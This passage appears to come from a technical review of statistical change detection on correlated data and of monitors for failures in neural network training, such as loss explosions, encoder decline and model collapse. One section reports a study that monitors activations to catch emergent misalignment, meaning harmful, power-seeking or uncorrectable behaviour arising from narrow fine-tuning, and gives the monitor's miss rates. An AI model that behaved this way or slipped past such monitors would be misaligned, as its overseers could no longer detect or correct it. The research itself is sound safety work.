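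Dylewsky also warns of a "prosecutor's fallacy". Researchers tend to test the indicators on records they chose because a sudden shift occurred. Even if variance rose before many of those shifts, that is weak evidence that it predicts them unless such rises are rare in comparable records without a shift. A developer who looked for rising variance only in the logs of crashed training runs would make the same mistake.

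There seems to be no published test of whether critical slowing down precedes failures in neural network training. *TokaMind for Power Grid* (2026) combines indicators of critical slowing down with a machine-learning model, but uses them to decide when to trust the model's predictions about a power grid.

The standard indicators may also need changes to work on training runs. In the simplest model of training, gradient descent near a minimum, each update multiplies a weight's deviation from the best value by 1 − η*a* and adds noise, where η is the learning rate and *a* is the curvature of the loss. The deviation is then an AR(1) process with φ = 1 − η*a*. Training becomes unstable when η*a* exceeds 2, so that φ is below −1. As η*a* approaches 2, the variance rises, but the lag-1 correlation falls towards −1 because each update overshoots the minimum by more.

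A developer would normally monitor the loss, which in this model is proportional to the square of the deviation. If the noise is normally distributed, the loss has a lag-1 correlation of φ². This correlation approaches 1 both near the instability and when the learning rate is very small and training is stable. Planned changes to the learning rate or batch size also alter the noise, so the variance of the loss can rise or fall in a healthy run.

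## Ways to correct for dependence, and what they cost

Autocorrelation with φ = 0.5 reduces the approximate ARL of a standard CUSUM from 285 readings to 16. An operator can restore the intended false alarm rate in several ways, but they generally slow detection. Some of the added delay is unavoidable, because positively correlated readings carry less information about the mean than independent ones.

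### Raising the threshold by the long-run variance

The simplest remedy is to keep the rule and raise its threshold. By the same approximation, a CUSUM with allowance 0.5 needs a threshold of 11.9 instead of 5 to bring the ARL back to 285 at φ = 0.5. This increases the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 8 readings to 18. As the target ARL increases, the ratio of the two delays approaches the long-run variance, which is 3 at φ = 0.5 and 19 at φ = 0.9.

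The operator has to estimate the long-run variance from data that contain no change. The usual method is to add up the readings in blocks and divide the variance of the sums by the block length. Short blocks miss much of the correlation. At φ = 0.9, the true value is 19, but blocks of 10 readings give 7.3 on average and blocks of 100 give 17.2.

Steland (2023), in *Online Detection of Changes in Moment–Based Projections*, uses overlapping blocks of this kind in a monitor that decides when a neural network needs retraining. The monitor adds up the squares of the network's outputs since launch and compares the total with what the training sample would predict. With *m* training values and *k* new ones, the simplest version raises an alarm when the difference exceeds

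*c* × σ̂ × √*m* × (1 + *k*/*m*),

where σ̂ is the square root of the estimated long-run variance. The factor 1 + *k*/*m* allows for the error in the training average, which adds up with every new reading. With *c* = 2.24, the chance of ever raising a false alarm approaches 5% as the training sample grows.

After 1,000 training values and 1,000 new ones, the average has to move by 0.14 standard deviations to trigger an alarm if the values are independent, and by 0.25 if they follow an AR(1) process with φ = 0.5. Later changes take longer to detect because the total includes every reading since launch. With independent values and the same training sample, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 76 readings to trigger an alarm if it happens at launch, and about 840 if it happens after 10,000 clean readings.

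### Monitoring the residuals of a fitted model

Instead of adjusting the threshold, an operator can remove the correlation. This means fitting a time-series model to a quiet period, using it to forecast each reading from earlier ones, and monitoring the forecast errors, called residuals. For an AR(1) stream the residual is

*e*ₜ = (*y*ₜ − μ) − φ(*y*ₜ₋₁ − μ).

If the model is right and nothing has changed, the residuals are independent noise and the classical charts work with their usual limits.

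After a lasting shift in the mean, the first residual moves by the full shift, because its forecast still uses a reading from before the change. Later forecasts use readings that already contain the shift, so only a fraction 1 − φ of it remains in the residuals. Wieringa expresses this in standard deviations of the residuals. A shift of δ overall standard deviations moves them by

δ/√(1 − φ²) once, and then by δ√((1 − φ)/(1 + φ)).

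With φ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the first residual moves by 2.3 standard deviations and the later ones by 0.23. A chart with limits at three standard deviations has a 24% chance of catching the change at the first residual. If it misses, the alarm takes another 293 readings on average, which is hardly better than the average of 370 readings between false alarms when nothing has changed.

Negative correlation instead makes the shift easier to see. With φ = −0.9, the later residuals move by 4.4 standard deviations.

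Wieringa compared the residual chart with a Shewhart chart on the original readings, setting the limits of both to give an in-control ARL of about 370. When the correlation is negative, the residual chart detects a shift faster, and is even faster than a Shewhart chart on independent data. When the correlation is positive, the chart on the original readings is faster unless φ is extremely close to 1. At φ = 0.99, a shift of one standard deviation in the readings moves the first residual by 7.1 of its own standard deviations, so the residual chart detects it almost at once.

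Wieringa also proposed a modified residual chart, which adds back the part of the shift that the forecast absorbs:

*u*ₜ = *y*ₜ − φ*y*ₜ₋₁ + φμ̂ₜ.

Here μ̂ₜ is an EWMA of the readings. As the EWMA moves to the new mean, *u*ₜ comes to reflect the whole shift. The table gives the average number of readings until an alarm at φ = 0.9. The residual chart's figures follow from Wieringa's formula, and the modified chart's come from his simulations.

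| Shift, in overall standard deviations | Shewhart chart, independent data | Residual chart | Modified, λ = 0.05 | Modified, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 223 | 67 | 77 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 10.7 | 12.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The modified chart detects the smallest shift three times as fast as the residual chart, but has little or no advantage for larger shifts. Wieringa concludes that for positive φ up to about 0.8, it performs almost as well as it would on independent data. The EWMA reintroduces some correlation, so the operator has to adjust the limits again. All these comparisons assume that the operator knows μ and φ exactly.

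Each of these charts checks one value at a time, so a CUSUM, which accumulates deviations across readings, is better at detecting the small shift that remains in the later residuals. By Siegmund's formula, a two-sided CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.23 with an in-control ARL of 370 needs about 84 readings on average to detect it, even without counting the first residual.

Evidence grows with the square of the shift, so at φ = 0.9 each later residual carries 1/19 as much evidence as an independent reading would. Raising the threshold led to the same factor of 19, so removing the correlation doesn't recover the lost information. The first residual after the shift is the exception, with as much evidence as 100 later ones.

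### Thinning and batching

Thinning keeps only every *k*th reading, which reduces the lag-1 correlation of an AR(1) stream from φ to φ^*k*. At φ = 0.9, keeping every 22nd reading reduces the correlation to 0.1, which is still enough to halve the ARL of a CUSUM. Keeping every 44th reduces it to 0.01. A CUSUM with allowance 0.5 and threshold 5 then has an in-control ARL of about 20,000 original readings and detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 440. A CUSUM on the residuals of all the readings, with the same in-control ARL, detects that shift after about 230.

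In this example, thinning roughly doubles the delay, but the operator doesn't have to model the correlation precisely. Thinning also discards 43 of every 44 readings, so it will usually miss a spike that lasts for a single reading. It works only if the correlation decays quickly, so it doesn't work for long-memory noise.

Batching averages consecutive groups of readings and so uses all the data, but neighbouring averages remain correlated because the last readings in one batch are correlated with the first readings in the next. At φ = 0.9, averages of 44 readings have a lag-1 correlation of 0.13. Shewhart averaged his resistance measurements in groups of four. Wieringa estimates φ at 0.55 for those measurements, and in an AR(1) stream with that φ, averages of four have a lag-1 correlation of 0.25. Limits based on the spread within batches would be too narrow, so an operator should set them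 from the spread between batch averages in a quiet period. Batching also delays the alarm until the end of a batch.

### Simulating the threshold

Simulation can set a threshold for almost any rule, as long as the operator has a realistic model of the healthy stream. Fan and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Fit an autoregressive model to a quiet period.
2. Simulate many streams from the model, each beginning with a quiet period of the same length.
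3. In each stream, re-estimate the model from the simulated quiet period, run the detector on the rest, and record the highest value of its statistic.
4. Choose the threshold that the desired share of these maxima exceeds, such as 5%.

Re-estimating the model in step 3 makes the threshold account for ordinary estimation error. It doesn't protect against choosing the wrong kind of model, because the simulated streams come from that same model.

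Fan and colleagues apply this procedure to AR(p)-FOCuS, their extension of FOCuS to streams in which each reading depends on the previous *p*. It begins by whitening the data, which means subtracting the part of each reading that the earlier ones predict:

*y*ₜ = *x*ₜ − ρ₁*x*ₜ₋₁ − … − ρₚ*x*ₜ₋ₚ.

If the mean of *x* shifts by μ, the mean of *y* shifts first by μ, then by (1 − ρ₁)μ, then by (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)μ, and so on until it settles after *p* steps. Ordinary FOCuS on whitened data tests for a constant shift, so it makes poor use of the first large residual. AR(*p*)-FOCuS tests for the actual pattern of shifts. It checks the *p* most recent starting points separately and can discard older ones as FOCuS does, so its average computing time per reading still grows only with log *n*.

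### How AR(p)-FOCuS performed

Fan and colleagues simulated streams of 10,000 readings in which the mean shifted halfway through each stream, by five times the standard deviation of the noise term. They used AR(1) streams with φ from 0.2 to 0.95, one AR(2) stream and one AR(3) stream, and repeated each simulation 100 times. All thresholds allowed a false alarm in 5% of streams.

When the detectors knew the true coefficients, all three methods (plain FOCuS, FOCuS on whitened data and AR(p)-FOCuS) were about equally fast at weak correlation. AR(p)-FOCuS did increasingly better than the others as the correlation increased, but these tests used an abrupt shift, which suits it well. At φ = 0.95, the first residual after the shift carries as much evidence as 400 later ones. A fault that develops over twenty readings would not produce such a residual.

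Estimation error can make AR(p)-FOCuS slower than plain FOCuS. This happened when the quiet period was short and the correlation was strong, and AR(p)-FOCuS became the faster method only as the quiet period grew. With 4,000 quiet readings, assuming too many coefficients did little harm, while assuming too few did more. Choosing the number automatically with a standard criterion worked almost as well as knowing it.

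Assuming correlation where there is none can also hide small shifts. On independent data with a shift of half a standard deviation, detection fell to nearly zero even for moderate assumed values of φ. With a shift of five standard deviations, detection stayed high even when the assumed φ was 0.9.

The researchers then ran the three methods on three datasets of performance data from telecommunications devices, each with about 800,000 readings. They fitted the models to 1,000 readings, allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm in a million readings, and restarted each detector after every alarm.

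| Dataset | Alarms: plain FOCuS | Alarms: FOCuS on whitened data | Alarms: AR(p)-FOCuS | Mean delay on shared changes, plain FOCuS | Mean delay on shared changes, AR(p)-FOCuS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 889 | 3,100 | 4,030 | 29.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 813 | 2,672 | 2,697 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1,340 | 2,519 | 2,890 | 42.0 | 6.4 |

Plain FOCuS needs a much higher threshold to keep its false alarm rate from rising on correlated data. It therefore often missed the return to normal after a short anomaly, and then missed the anomalies that followed. The detection delays are good evidence that AR(p)-FOCuS is faster on changes that both methods find. The alarm counts are harder to interpret because nobody had labelled the true changes. In the first dataset, AR(p)-FOCuS raised an alarm about every 200 readings. Those alarms are reliable only if a model fitted to 1,000 readings also describes the healthy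 behaviour of the other 799,000.

### Calibrating against healthy runs

An operator who has records of many healthy runs can set a threshold without modelling the correlation. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026) do this for e-processes in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*. They apply the e-process to *B* healthy reference runs of a fixed length, record the highest evidence in each, and sort these maxima from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value at position (1 − α)(*B* + 1), rounded up.

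If the new run is healthy and exchangeable with the reference runs, its maximum is equally likely to take any rank among all *B* + 1, ignoring ties. The chance that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most α. This bound holds however the readings within a run are correlated. It doesn't depend on the properties of an e-process either, so the method would work equally well for a CUSUM.

For α = 5%, the method needs at least 19 reference runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the largest of their maxima. The 5% is an average over possible reference sets. With 19 runs, there is a 14% chance of drawing a set whose threshold gives a false alarm rate above 10%. The guarantee also holds only up to the chosen run length, whereas the guarantee for the usual threshold of 1/α has no time limit.

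Ding and colleagues developed the method to make e-processes more sensitive, and their simulations used independent scores. With 499 reference runs of 2,000 readings, the median thresholds for four conformal test martingales were between 2.8 and 14.3 instead of the usual 20, and false alarm rates stayed close to 5%. The lowest threshold was for a cautious version that bets only after a trial bet has grown more than a hundredfold from its low point. In runs of 250 readings with a shift of one standard deviation halfway through, calibration raised this version's detection rate from 51% to 78%. The detection rates of the other three rose by at most three percentage points.

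Calibrating on autocorrelated runs would probably raise the threshold far above 20. Correlated readings are not exchangeable, so a conformal test martingale can accumulate evidence in every healthy run. The false alarm rate would still be correct, but the monitor might detect very little.

### Alarming only on changes above a stated size

Heinrichs combines a tolerated deviation with a correction for dependence. His monitor fits a smooth curve to the measured quality of a model and raises an alarm when the curve differs from the baseline by more than

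tolerance + a margin proportional to the long-run standard deviation.

The margin accounts for repeated checking over a fixed period. The guarantee is asymptotic and assumes that quality changes smoothly and that the noise around it is stationary.

Heinrichs tested the monitor on simulated accuracy scores with a noise level of five percentage points. Each stream had five equal periods, with the first as the baseline. The table shows how often two monitors raised a false alarm when accuracy stayed constant and the tolerance was zero; the intended rate was 5%. The correlated noise had a lag-1 correlation of 0.4, and the CUSUM used the ordinary variance.

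| Readings per period | Heinrichs's monitor, independent noise | Heinrichs's monitor, correlated noise | CUSUM, independent noise | CUSUM, correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.9% | 20.6% | 3.5% | 12.0% |
| 100 | 2.4% | 13.1% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 6.8% | 3.4% | 12.9% |

With few readings, the corrected monitor did worse than the uncorrected CUSUM, probably in part because its estimate of the long-run variance was poor. With more readings, the corrected monitor's false alarm rate fell but the CUSUM's did not, because the CUSUM's formula uses the wrong variance however much data there is.

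A tolerance of one percentage point lowered the false-alarm rate for correlated noise to 1.3% with 200 readings per period, but only to 18.1% with 40. In other streams, accuracy dropped abruptly by exactly the tolerated 20 points, which violates the assumption that accuracy changes smoothly. The monitor raised an alarm in 10% to 23% of these cases, compared with the intended 5%.

The tolerance also makes it hard to detect changes that are only slightly larger. With independent noise and 40 readings per period, the monitor detected a 20-point drop in 99.7% of streams when the tolerance was 14 points, but in only 42% when it was 18.

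### Trends, changing variance and faults in the quiet period

Most of these corrections assume that healthy readings fluctuate around a fixed level, but training loss does not. A trend can also distort the estimated correlation. If the mean of independent readings climbs steadily by five standard deviations during the quiet period, their estimated lag-1 correlation is about 0.68. The residuals from an AR(1) model with that coefficient would retain only a third of any later shift, and the continuing trend would still eventually trigger an alarm.

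Subtracting each reading from the next removes a linear trend. But this is the residual formula with φ = 1, so a lasting shift appears in only one difference.

Calibration against whole runs handles trends better, because it requires the runs to be exchangeable but not the readings within them. If the loss falls in the same way in every healthy run, the maxima from the reference runs already include the effect of that fall. But the reference runs have to match the new one in model size, data and training schedule, which may be expensive for a large model.

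A change in the noise level can cause false alarms even if the mean and the correlation stay the same. If the standard deviation of the residuals rises by half, limits set at three of the old standard deviations are only two of the new ones from the mean. The share of residuals outside the limits rises to 4.6%, which is 66 a day if the monitor checks every minute. Heinrichs notes that his results extend to a long-run variance that changes smoothly, but the monitor would then have to keep re-estimating it.

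A quiet period that already contains the fault is harder to notice. Suppose the readings are independent and their mean rises by two standard deviations halfway through the quiet period. Fitting an AR(1) model to this period gives φ = 0.5, a mean halfway between the two levels and an inflated noise level. If the fault continues, the residual chart flags 0.24% of the faulty readings, slightly less than the 0.27% expected from a healthy stream.

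Simulated thresholds have the same error, because they come from the same fitted model. Thresholds set from reference runs can also be wrong if some of those runs had an undetected fault. With 499 runs and α = 5%, the threshold is the 25th-largest of the runs' maxima, so 25 such runs are enough to raise it to the level of a faulty run.

Shewhart's resistance measurements show how hard it can be to tell the two situations apart. Wieringa treats their autocorrelation as normal, and his residual charts flag only two or three of the 204 readings as suspicious. But the search that followed Shewhart's own alarms found causes, and the measurements stayed within much tighter limits once engineers had removed those causes. So at least some of the variation that would count as normal under a time-series model may have come from fixable faults.

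## Training experiments in which the failure was known

Shewhart could judge his alarms only by searching for causes afterwards. In training experiments, researchers can cause the failure themselves, or measure it with information that the monitor doesn't receive, so they know when it began and can calculate the detection delay. To calculate the lead time, they also need to know when the damage occurred. They need runs without a failure to estimate the false alarm rate.

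If the onset of a failure is unknown, an alarm that comes after it can look like a success. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) shows this for text that language models generate word by word. A rule that flags a response once it reaches the length limit separated failed responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, but never raised an alarm before the failure began. Even random alarms separated the two groups well, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.90, probably because failed responses are longer and so have more chances to trigger an alarm. Random alarms came before the onset in 14% to 22% of failures. A rule that detects repeated phrases gave early alarms in only 12% to 14%, though it raised fewer false alarms. Early alarms are therefore weak evidence that a rule can predict failure unless they come more often than random alarms do.

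### Encoders that got worse while their signals improved

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, for other programs to use. In self-supervised training, it learns from unlabelled images. Developers have no correct answers to check it against, so they monitor the loss and various statistics of the features. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) tested whether these signals show when an encoder loses something it had learned.

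Kakati generated the images with a simulator of particle showers in a detector. Three numbers, called factors, determine what each image looks like. Two describe the shower's shape and one its energy. In training, the encoder received two versions of each image with the same factors but different random grain. The training objective, a reduced form of a method called LeJEPA, favoured similar outputs for both versions, so it did not reward the encoder for discarding the factors. At each checkpoint, Kakati measured how well a linear formula could recover the factors from the features. This score, called readability, is the average share of the factors' variance that the formula explains on new images.

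In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, fell abruptly and never returned to its peak. A run counted as declining if its readability ended at least 0.07 below its peak, and the onset was the first checkpoint at which a fifth of the drop had occurred. Kakati chose this rule after looking at most of the runs, then applied it unchanged to later ones.

Meanwhile the training loss kept falling, and RankMe, which estimates how many directions the features effectively use, rose. Developers usually take a fall in RankMe as a sign of collapse, so the rise made the decline look like progress. Features can spread over more directions and still carry less information about a particular factor.

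Kakati followed eleven such signals and compared declining runs with healthy runs from the same settings. On eight of the eleven, the declining runs scored better than the healthy ones at every checkpoint after the onset. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss or the highest RankMe would have chosen one at or after the onset in every declining run. The median reduction in readability was 0.21, the same as from keeping the last checkpoint.

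### The alarm audit

An alarm rule doesn't need a signal to get worse, only to change. Kakati therefore ran CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley on every signal, in both directions, on 41 runs. Of these, 28 declined and 13 did not. Two declines came too late to score, which left 26. An alarm counted as timely if it came within ten epochs of the onset, before or after. (An epoch was 500 training steps, and most runs lasted 300 epochs.)

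Each threshold was 1.1 times the highest value that the rule reached on four control runs, which used a different distribution of shapes and did not decline. Kakati tried two ways of preparing the readings:

- The initial procedure standardised each run by its own mean and standard deviation over epochs 30 to 60.
- The control-referenced procedure took the change in a signal over ten epochs, subtracted the median change in the control runs at the same epoch, and divided by the controls' usual variability.

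In the initial procedure, the quiet period sometimes contains a fault, since seven of the 26 onsets fell between epochs 30 and 60. The control-referenced procedure avoids this problem and also accounts for a signal's normal trend during training. Kakati designed it after seeing the initial results.

The best combinations of signal and rule gave timely alarms in nine of the 26 declines.

| Signal | Timely alarms in 26 declines | Alarms in 13 runs without a decline |
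|---|---|---|
| SIGReg, the part of the loss that keeps outputs close to a normal distribution | 9 | 2 |
| α-ReQ, which measures how unevenly the features spread (version without centring) | 9 | 5 |
| TwoNN, an estimate of the features' dimension | 9 | 6 or 7 |

RankMe reached six timely alarms, the loss four, and LiDAR, another measure of effective dimension, three.

Even nine timely alarms in 26 declines may overstate how well these monitors work. The audit used one checkpoint every ten epochs, so the timely window covers about three readings, out of 28 in the longer runs and 13 in the shorter ones. A rule that raised one alarm per run at a random checkpoint would be timely in 11% to 23% of declines, or about three to six of the 26. Kakati picked the best results afterwards from more than 150 combinations of signal, rule and procedure, and one of them could plausibly have reached nine by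 chance. SIGReg is the most convincing because it raised few false alarms, but six of its nine timely alarms came from the wider of two network designs, whose runs were monitored for a shorter period.

The thresholds had no guaranteed false alarm rate. If the healthy runs had been exchangeable with the four controls, a threshold at the controls' maximum would have given each healthy run at most a one-in-five chance of a false alarm, or fewer than three in 13 runs on average. TwoNN raised six or seven false alarms. One likely reason is that the controls came from a different shape distribution than the healthy runs.

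### When the same rules worked

One signal in the audit, LiDAR, did much better because of a mistake in the first evaluation. LiDAR compares groups of related images and measures how evenly the differences between groups spread over the features. Kakati meant each group to contain versions of one image with the same shape and energy, but the first evaluation drew a new shape for every image in a group and kept only the energy the same.

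With these groups, CUSUM and EWMA under the control-referenced procedure gave timely alarms in 23 to 25 of the 26 declines and at most one false alarm in the 13 healthy runs. The same rules caught at most one decline with the intended groups, so the poor results elsewhere came from the signals at least as much as from the rules.

The mistaken version worked because its groups differed mainly in energy. The strongest direction in LiDAR's calculation therefore tracked energy, and it weakened when the encoder began to lose energy information. Kakati checked this by adding noise to the features of 21 runs that had not declined. Noise in the direction that encodes energy triggered timely alarms in 12 to 14 of the runs, while noise in the direction that encodes shape triggered no timely alarms.

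A developer could not use this monitor on ordinary photographs, because building the groups requires knowing the hidden factors and varying some while holding another fixed. LiDAR also rose during the decline, so anyone using it as a quality score would have concluded that quality was improving.

The study covers one image generator and small encoders, most with 0.7 million parameters. Ten runs with a different training objective, which reconstructs hidden parts of each image, showed no decline. The study shows that a dashboard can look healthy during a real decline, but it is too narrow to show how common such declines are.

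### Emergent misalignment during fine-tuning

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave harmfully on unrelated ones. Developers can test for it by asking a model many questions and grading the answers, but doing this at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues built a monitor that needs less compute and uses the model's internal activations, described in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026).

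They began with seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). For each trait, they ran the original model with instructions that expressed the trait and with instructions that contradicted it. The difference between the average activations gives a direction **d** for that trait. At each checkpoint, they averaged the activations **h** over 115 neutral prompts and calculated

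drift along a trait = (**h** now − **h** before fine-tuning) · **d**.

A statistical model then used the seven drift values to predict the share of misaligned answers. The monitor raised an alarm when this prediction exceeded 6%. The researchers chose this threshold on four calibration datasets before testing on three others.

The test covered 468 checkpoints from 36 runs of four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. By the graded answers, 217 checkpoints were above 6%. The monitor missed four of these (1.8%) and flagged five of the other 251 (2.0%). A monitor that used only the training loss missed 47% of the checkpoints above 6% and flagged 16% of the others.

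Despite this accuracy, the monitor gave almost no advance warning. In the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the misaligned share of graded answers crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The median lead time was zero and the mean was 0.4 training steps. Short lead times are expected because the statistical model was trained to estimate the current share of misaligned answers, not a future one. The monitor is mainly useful for deciding when to run the expensive test.

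All five false positives occurred in runs that later crossed the threshold, which makes them less worrying than the 2.0% rate alone would. None of the 12 runs that stayed below the threshold triggered an alarm, but with so few runs, the true false alarm rate per run could still be as high as about 22% at the 95% confidence level. All 12 also used the same dataset, which consisted of number sequences that barely changed the activations.

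A harder comparison used advice about extreme sports. The researchers trained each model on dangerous answers in some runs and on harmless answers to the same questions in others. In two of the four models, the harmless training moved the activations 65% and 72% as far as the dangerous training did. With its threshold unchanged, the monitor flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones, so it was not just detecting that the model had changed.

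The monitor's calibration was unreliable under other conditions. In the main tests, the researchers trained a small set of added weights. When they updated all the weights instead, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. It missed every dangerous checkpoint on a 14-billion-parameter model from outside the calibration set, though recalibrating on that model reduced the miss rate to 16%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training started, and recalibration did not make it reliable on them.

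### Self-training runs that all degrade

Language models that train repeatedly on their own output tend to get worse, which researchers call model collapse. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) trained GPT-2, a small language model, in this way for nine generations. The experiment used 15 settings for how the model sampled its training text, with five runs of each. A run counted as degraded once the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on a novel it had not trained on doubled from its initial value.

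The alarm rules use the word frequencies in the model's output. Richness is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different words, so it falls by one bit when the vocabulary halves. Min-entropy is −log₂ of the most common word's share of the text, so it rises by one bit when that share halves. Collision entropy gives common words more weight than richness does, but less than min-entropy does. Lead time here is the number of generations between the first alarm and the doubling of perplexity.

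| Alarm rule | Runs with an alarm, of 75 | Median lead | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile rule: richness or min-entropy changes by over 1 bit, or they move in opposite directions by over 0.2 bits each | 75 | 1 | −1 to 3 |
| Collision entropy changes by over 1 bit | 65 | 1 | −6 to 2 |
| Richness falls by over 1 bit | 40 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Collision entropy falls by over 1 bit | 33 | −1 | −6 to 1 |

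The rules that watch only for a fall miss many runs because high-temperature sampling makes the text more varied as the model gets worse.

As Srivastava points out, the experiment cannot estimate a false alarm rate because all 75 runs eventually degrade, so no alarm can count as false. A rule that raised an alarm at generation 1 of every run, regardless of the text, would also score 75 out of 75 and have the longest possible lead times.

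The profile rule's lead also depends on its thresholds. Srivastava replaced the one-bit limits with limits of about 2.8 bits for richness and 3.4 bits for min-entropy, based on the variation among texts from the original model. The rule then raised an alarm in only 63 runs, and the median alarm came one generation after the damage.

Srivastava ran a few healthy controls separately. The profile rule raised no alarm in six runs without training, but it raised one in each of the three runs that trained on human text, even though perplexity in those runs improved to 0.60 times its initial value. The rule detects changes in the model's vocabulary, which learning from good text also causes.

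In another test, Srivastava fixed a detector and its threshold before applying them to a different model family. The detector ranked all six degraded runs above all six healthy ones, but the threshold misclassified three of the healthy runs. The healthy runs had used a different training recipe from the degraded ones, so the ranking may have reflected the recipe rather than damage. Whether a run counted as degraded also depended on the reference text. Of 15 later runs in the same family, 11 counted as degraded with *Sense and Sensibility* and all 15 with *Moby Dick*.

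*Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026) set a stricter standard for systems that take their own output as input. It required every detector to have a false positive rate between 3% and 7% before testing. Neither the standard detectors nor Mullett's own reached an acceptable result under this rule. The comparison did not yet include language-model training.

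### Spectral alignment before loss explosions

The monitors above check for statistical traces of a failure. *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a signal based on a theory of how the failure develops. The signal is for runs in which the loss shoots up and does not recover.

Each layer of a network multiplies its input **h** by a matrix of weights, which stretches some directions more than others. Let **u** be the direction that it stretches most. The spectral alignment of an input is the cosine of the angle between the two:

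**h** · **u** / (‖**h**‖ ‖**u**‖).

In a healthy layer, some inputs have positive values and others have negative values. If nearly all the values have the same sign, the layer treats different inputs alike. Qiu and colleagues argue that training updates then keep stretching the same direction, which enlarges the activations and gradients until the loss explodes. Their derivation uses approximations and covers a simple network rather than the transformers they tested.

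They reproduced two known kinds of explosion:

| Model and cause | Average alignment reaches about −0.2 | Loss explodes | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, low-precision arithmetic in the attention layers | By step 6,671 | About step 11,000 | About 4,300 steps |
| Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, learning rate too high | By step 76 | About step 647 | About 570 steps |

In the GPT-2 run, the size of the weight matrix began to look abnormal only around step 8,000. In the matching stable runs, the average alignment stayed near zero.

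These are the longest lead times in steps among the experiments here, but the evidence for them is thin. The researchers had one unstable and one stable run for each kind of explosion, and they judged the warning from the shape of the distribution without setting a threshold in advance. They also chose which layer to examine after finding where the instability arose. A developer monitoring a new run would have to watch many layers and would risk more false alarms. The GPT-2 comparison covers only 90 steps, so it can't show how often a healthy layer's alignment drifts to one side during the rest of training.

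### Curvature and loss spikes

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, try to explain loss spikes, which are sudden rises in the loss that later subside. They start from the stability limit for plain gradient descent, which is a curvature of 2/η at learning rate η, and extend it to Adam, the optimizer that most language-model developers use in some form.

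Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients *g*²:

*v*ₜ = β₂*v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)*g*ₜ².

As training succeeds, gradients shrink and *v* falls, which makes the effective steps larger. Eventually the curvature, divided in the same way, exceeds 2/η and the gradients start to grow. A larger *v* would restore stability, but with the common setting β₂ = 0.999, *v*, a running average, still consists mostly of old, small gradients, so it keeps falling for a while and the instability builds into a spike. In a one-variable example with β₂ = 0.99, *v* kept falling for 63 steps after the curvature crossed the limit.

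The largest curvature in any direction is an imperfect predictor, because the loss can keep falling while the weights move in other directions. For one step of gradient descent, with gradient **g** and matrix of second derivatives *H*,

change in loss ≈ −η‖**g**‖² + ½η² **g**ᵀ*H***g**.

This is positive when the curvature along the gradient, **g**ᵀ*H***g**/‖**g**‖², exceeds 2/η. For Adam, Bai and colleagues use the same ratio with their adjusted curvature. The threshold comes from theory, so no one has to fit it to earlier failures.

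In a small network with seven spikes, the largest curvature crossed the limit at ten steps, but spikes came only when the curvature along the gradient crossed it too. The researchers then trained a transformer with about 10 million parameters, which also had seven spikes. Random variation between batches made the predictor noisy, so they required it to stay above the limit for three consecutive steps. With this requirement, the predictor matched all seven spikes.

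The three-step version, however, is available too late to be a forecast. Its value at step *t* is the minimum over steps *t* − 1, *t* and *t* + 1, so a monitor can't calculate it until after step *t* + 1. Even the original version only predicts whether the next update will raise the loss. The largest curvature may give slightly more notice, but it is also more likely to raise false alarms. In another small network, it crossed the limit at epoch 179, five epochs before the spike.

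The transformer test covers a single run, and its only healthy data are the calm stretches between spikes. Theory fixed the limit, but the researchers added the three-step requirement to deal with noise in that run, so the final rule was not fully settled in advance. They found the same pattern in the one spike they examined in a 187-million-parameter model. They note that the calculation requires a lot of computing power for models much above 200 million parameters.

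The evidence is stronger for the mechanism than for the alarm, because Bai and colleagues also tested the supposed cause by changing it. Lowering β₂ made *v* respond faster and reduced the number of spikes in both transformers. A warning is less important if a developer can prevent the failure this way.

### What stopping the flagged runs would save

Zhao and colleagues included healthy runs in their test and set each threshold on runs from other sources, which makes the test a useful comparison. The best usable monitor, which applied a machine-learning method called boosted trees to statistics of the training curves, caught 41% of failures. Language models that read the run's records caught 22% to 36%.

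For the failures that the best monitor caught, the median lead time was 60% of the run's planned length. This is partly because the monitor tended to raise alarms early. Its false alarms came with about 83% of the run left on average, so it seems to flag many runs that look risky almost from the start. A random alarm that early would also have a long lead time if the run later failed.

Stopping every flagged run would have avoided wasted training equal to an average of 20% of the planned length per failed run, counting missed failures as zero, but it would also have cut an average of 17% from each healthy run. Over the 100 failed and 200 healthy runs, this is about 20 full runs' worth of wasted training avoided and 34 of useful training lost. A developer who paused flagged runs and resumed the healthy ones from a checkpoint would lose far less useful training.

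## What logs of large training runs show

In a real training run, nobody plants the failure or knows when it will begin. Some of the most detailed public logs of such runs come from *K2-Horizon*, whose developers trained six language models. The largest has 375 billion parameters. Its pretraining took 450,000 steps, and a monitor could rewind the run automatically.

### A monitor with fixed thresholds

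Every 30 minutes, the monitor read the last 35 minutes of training loss and applied two rules:

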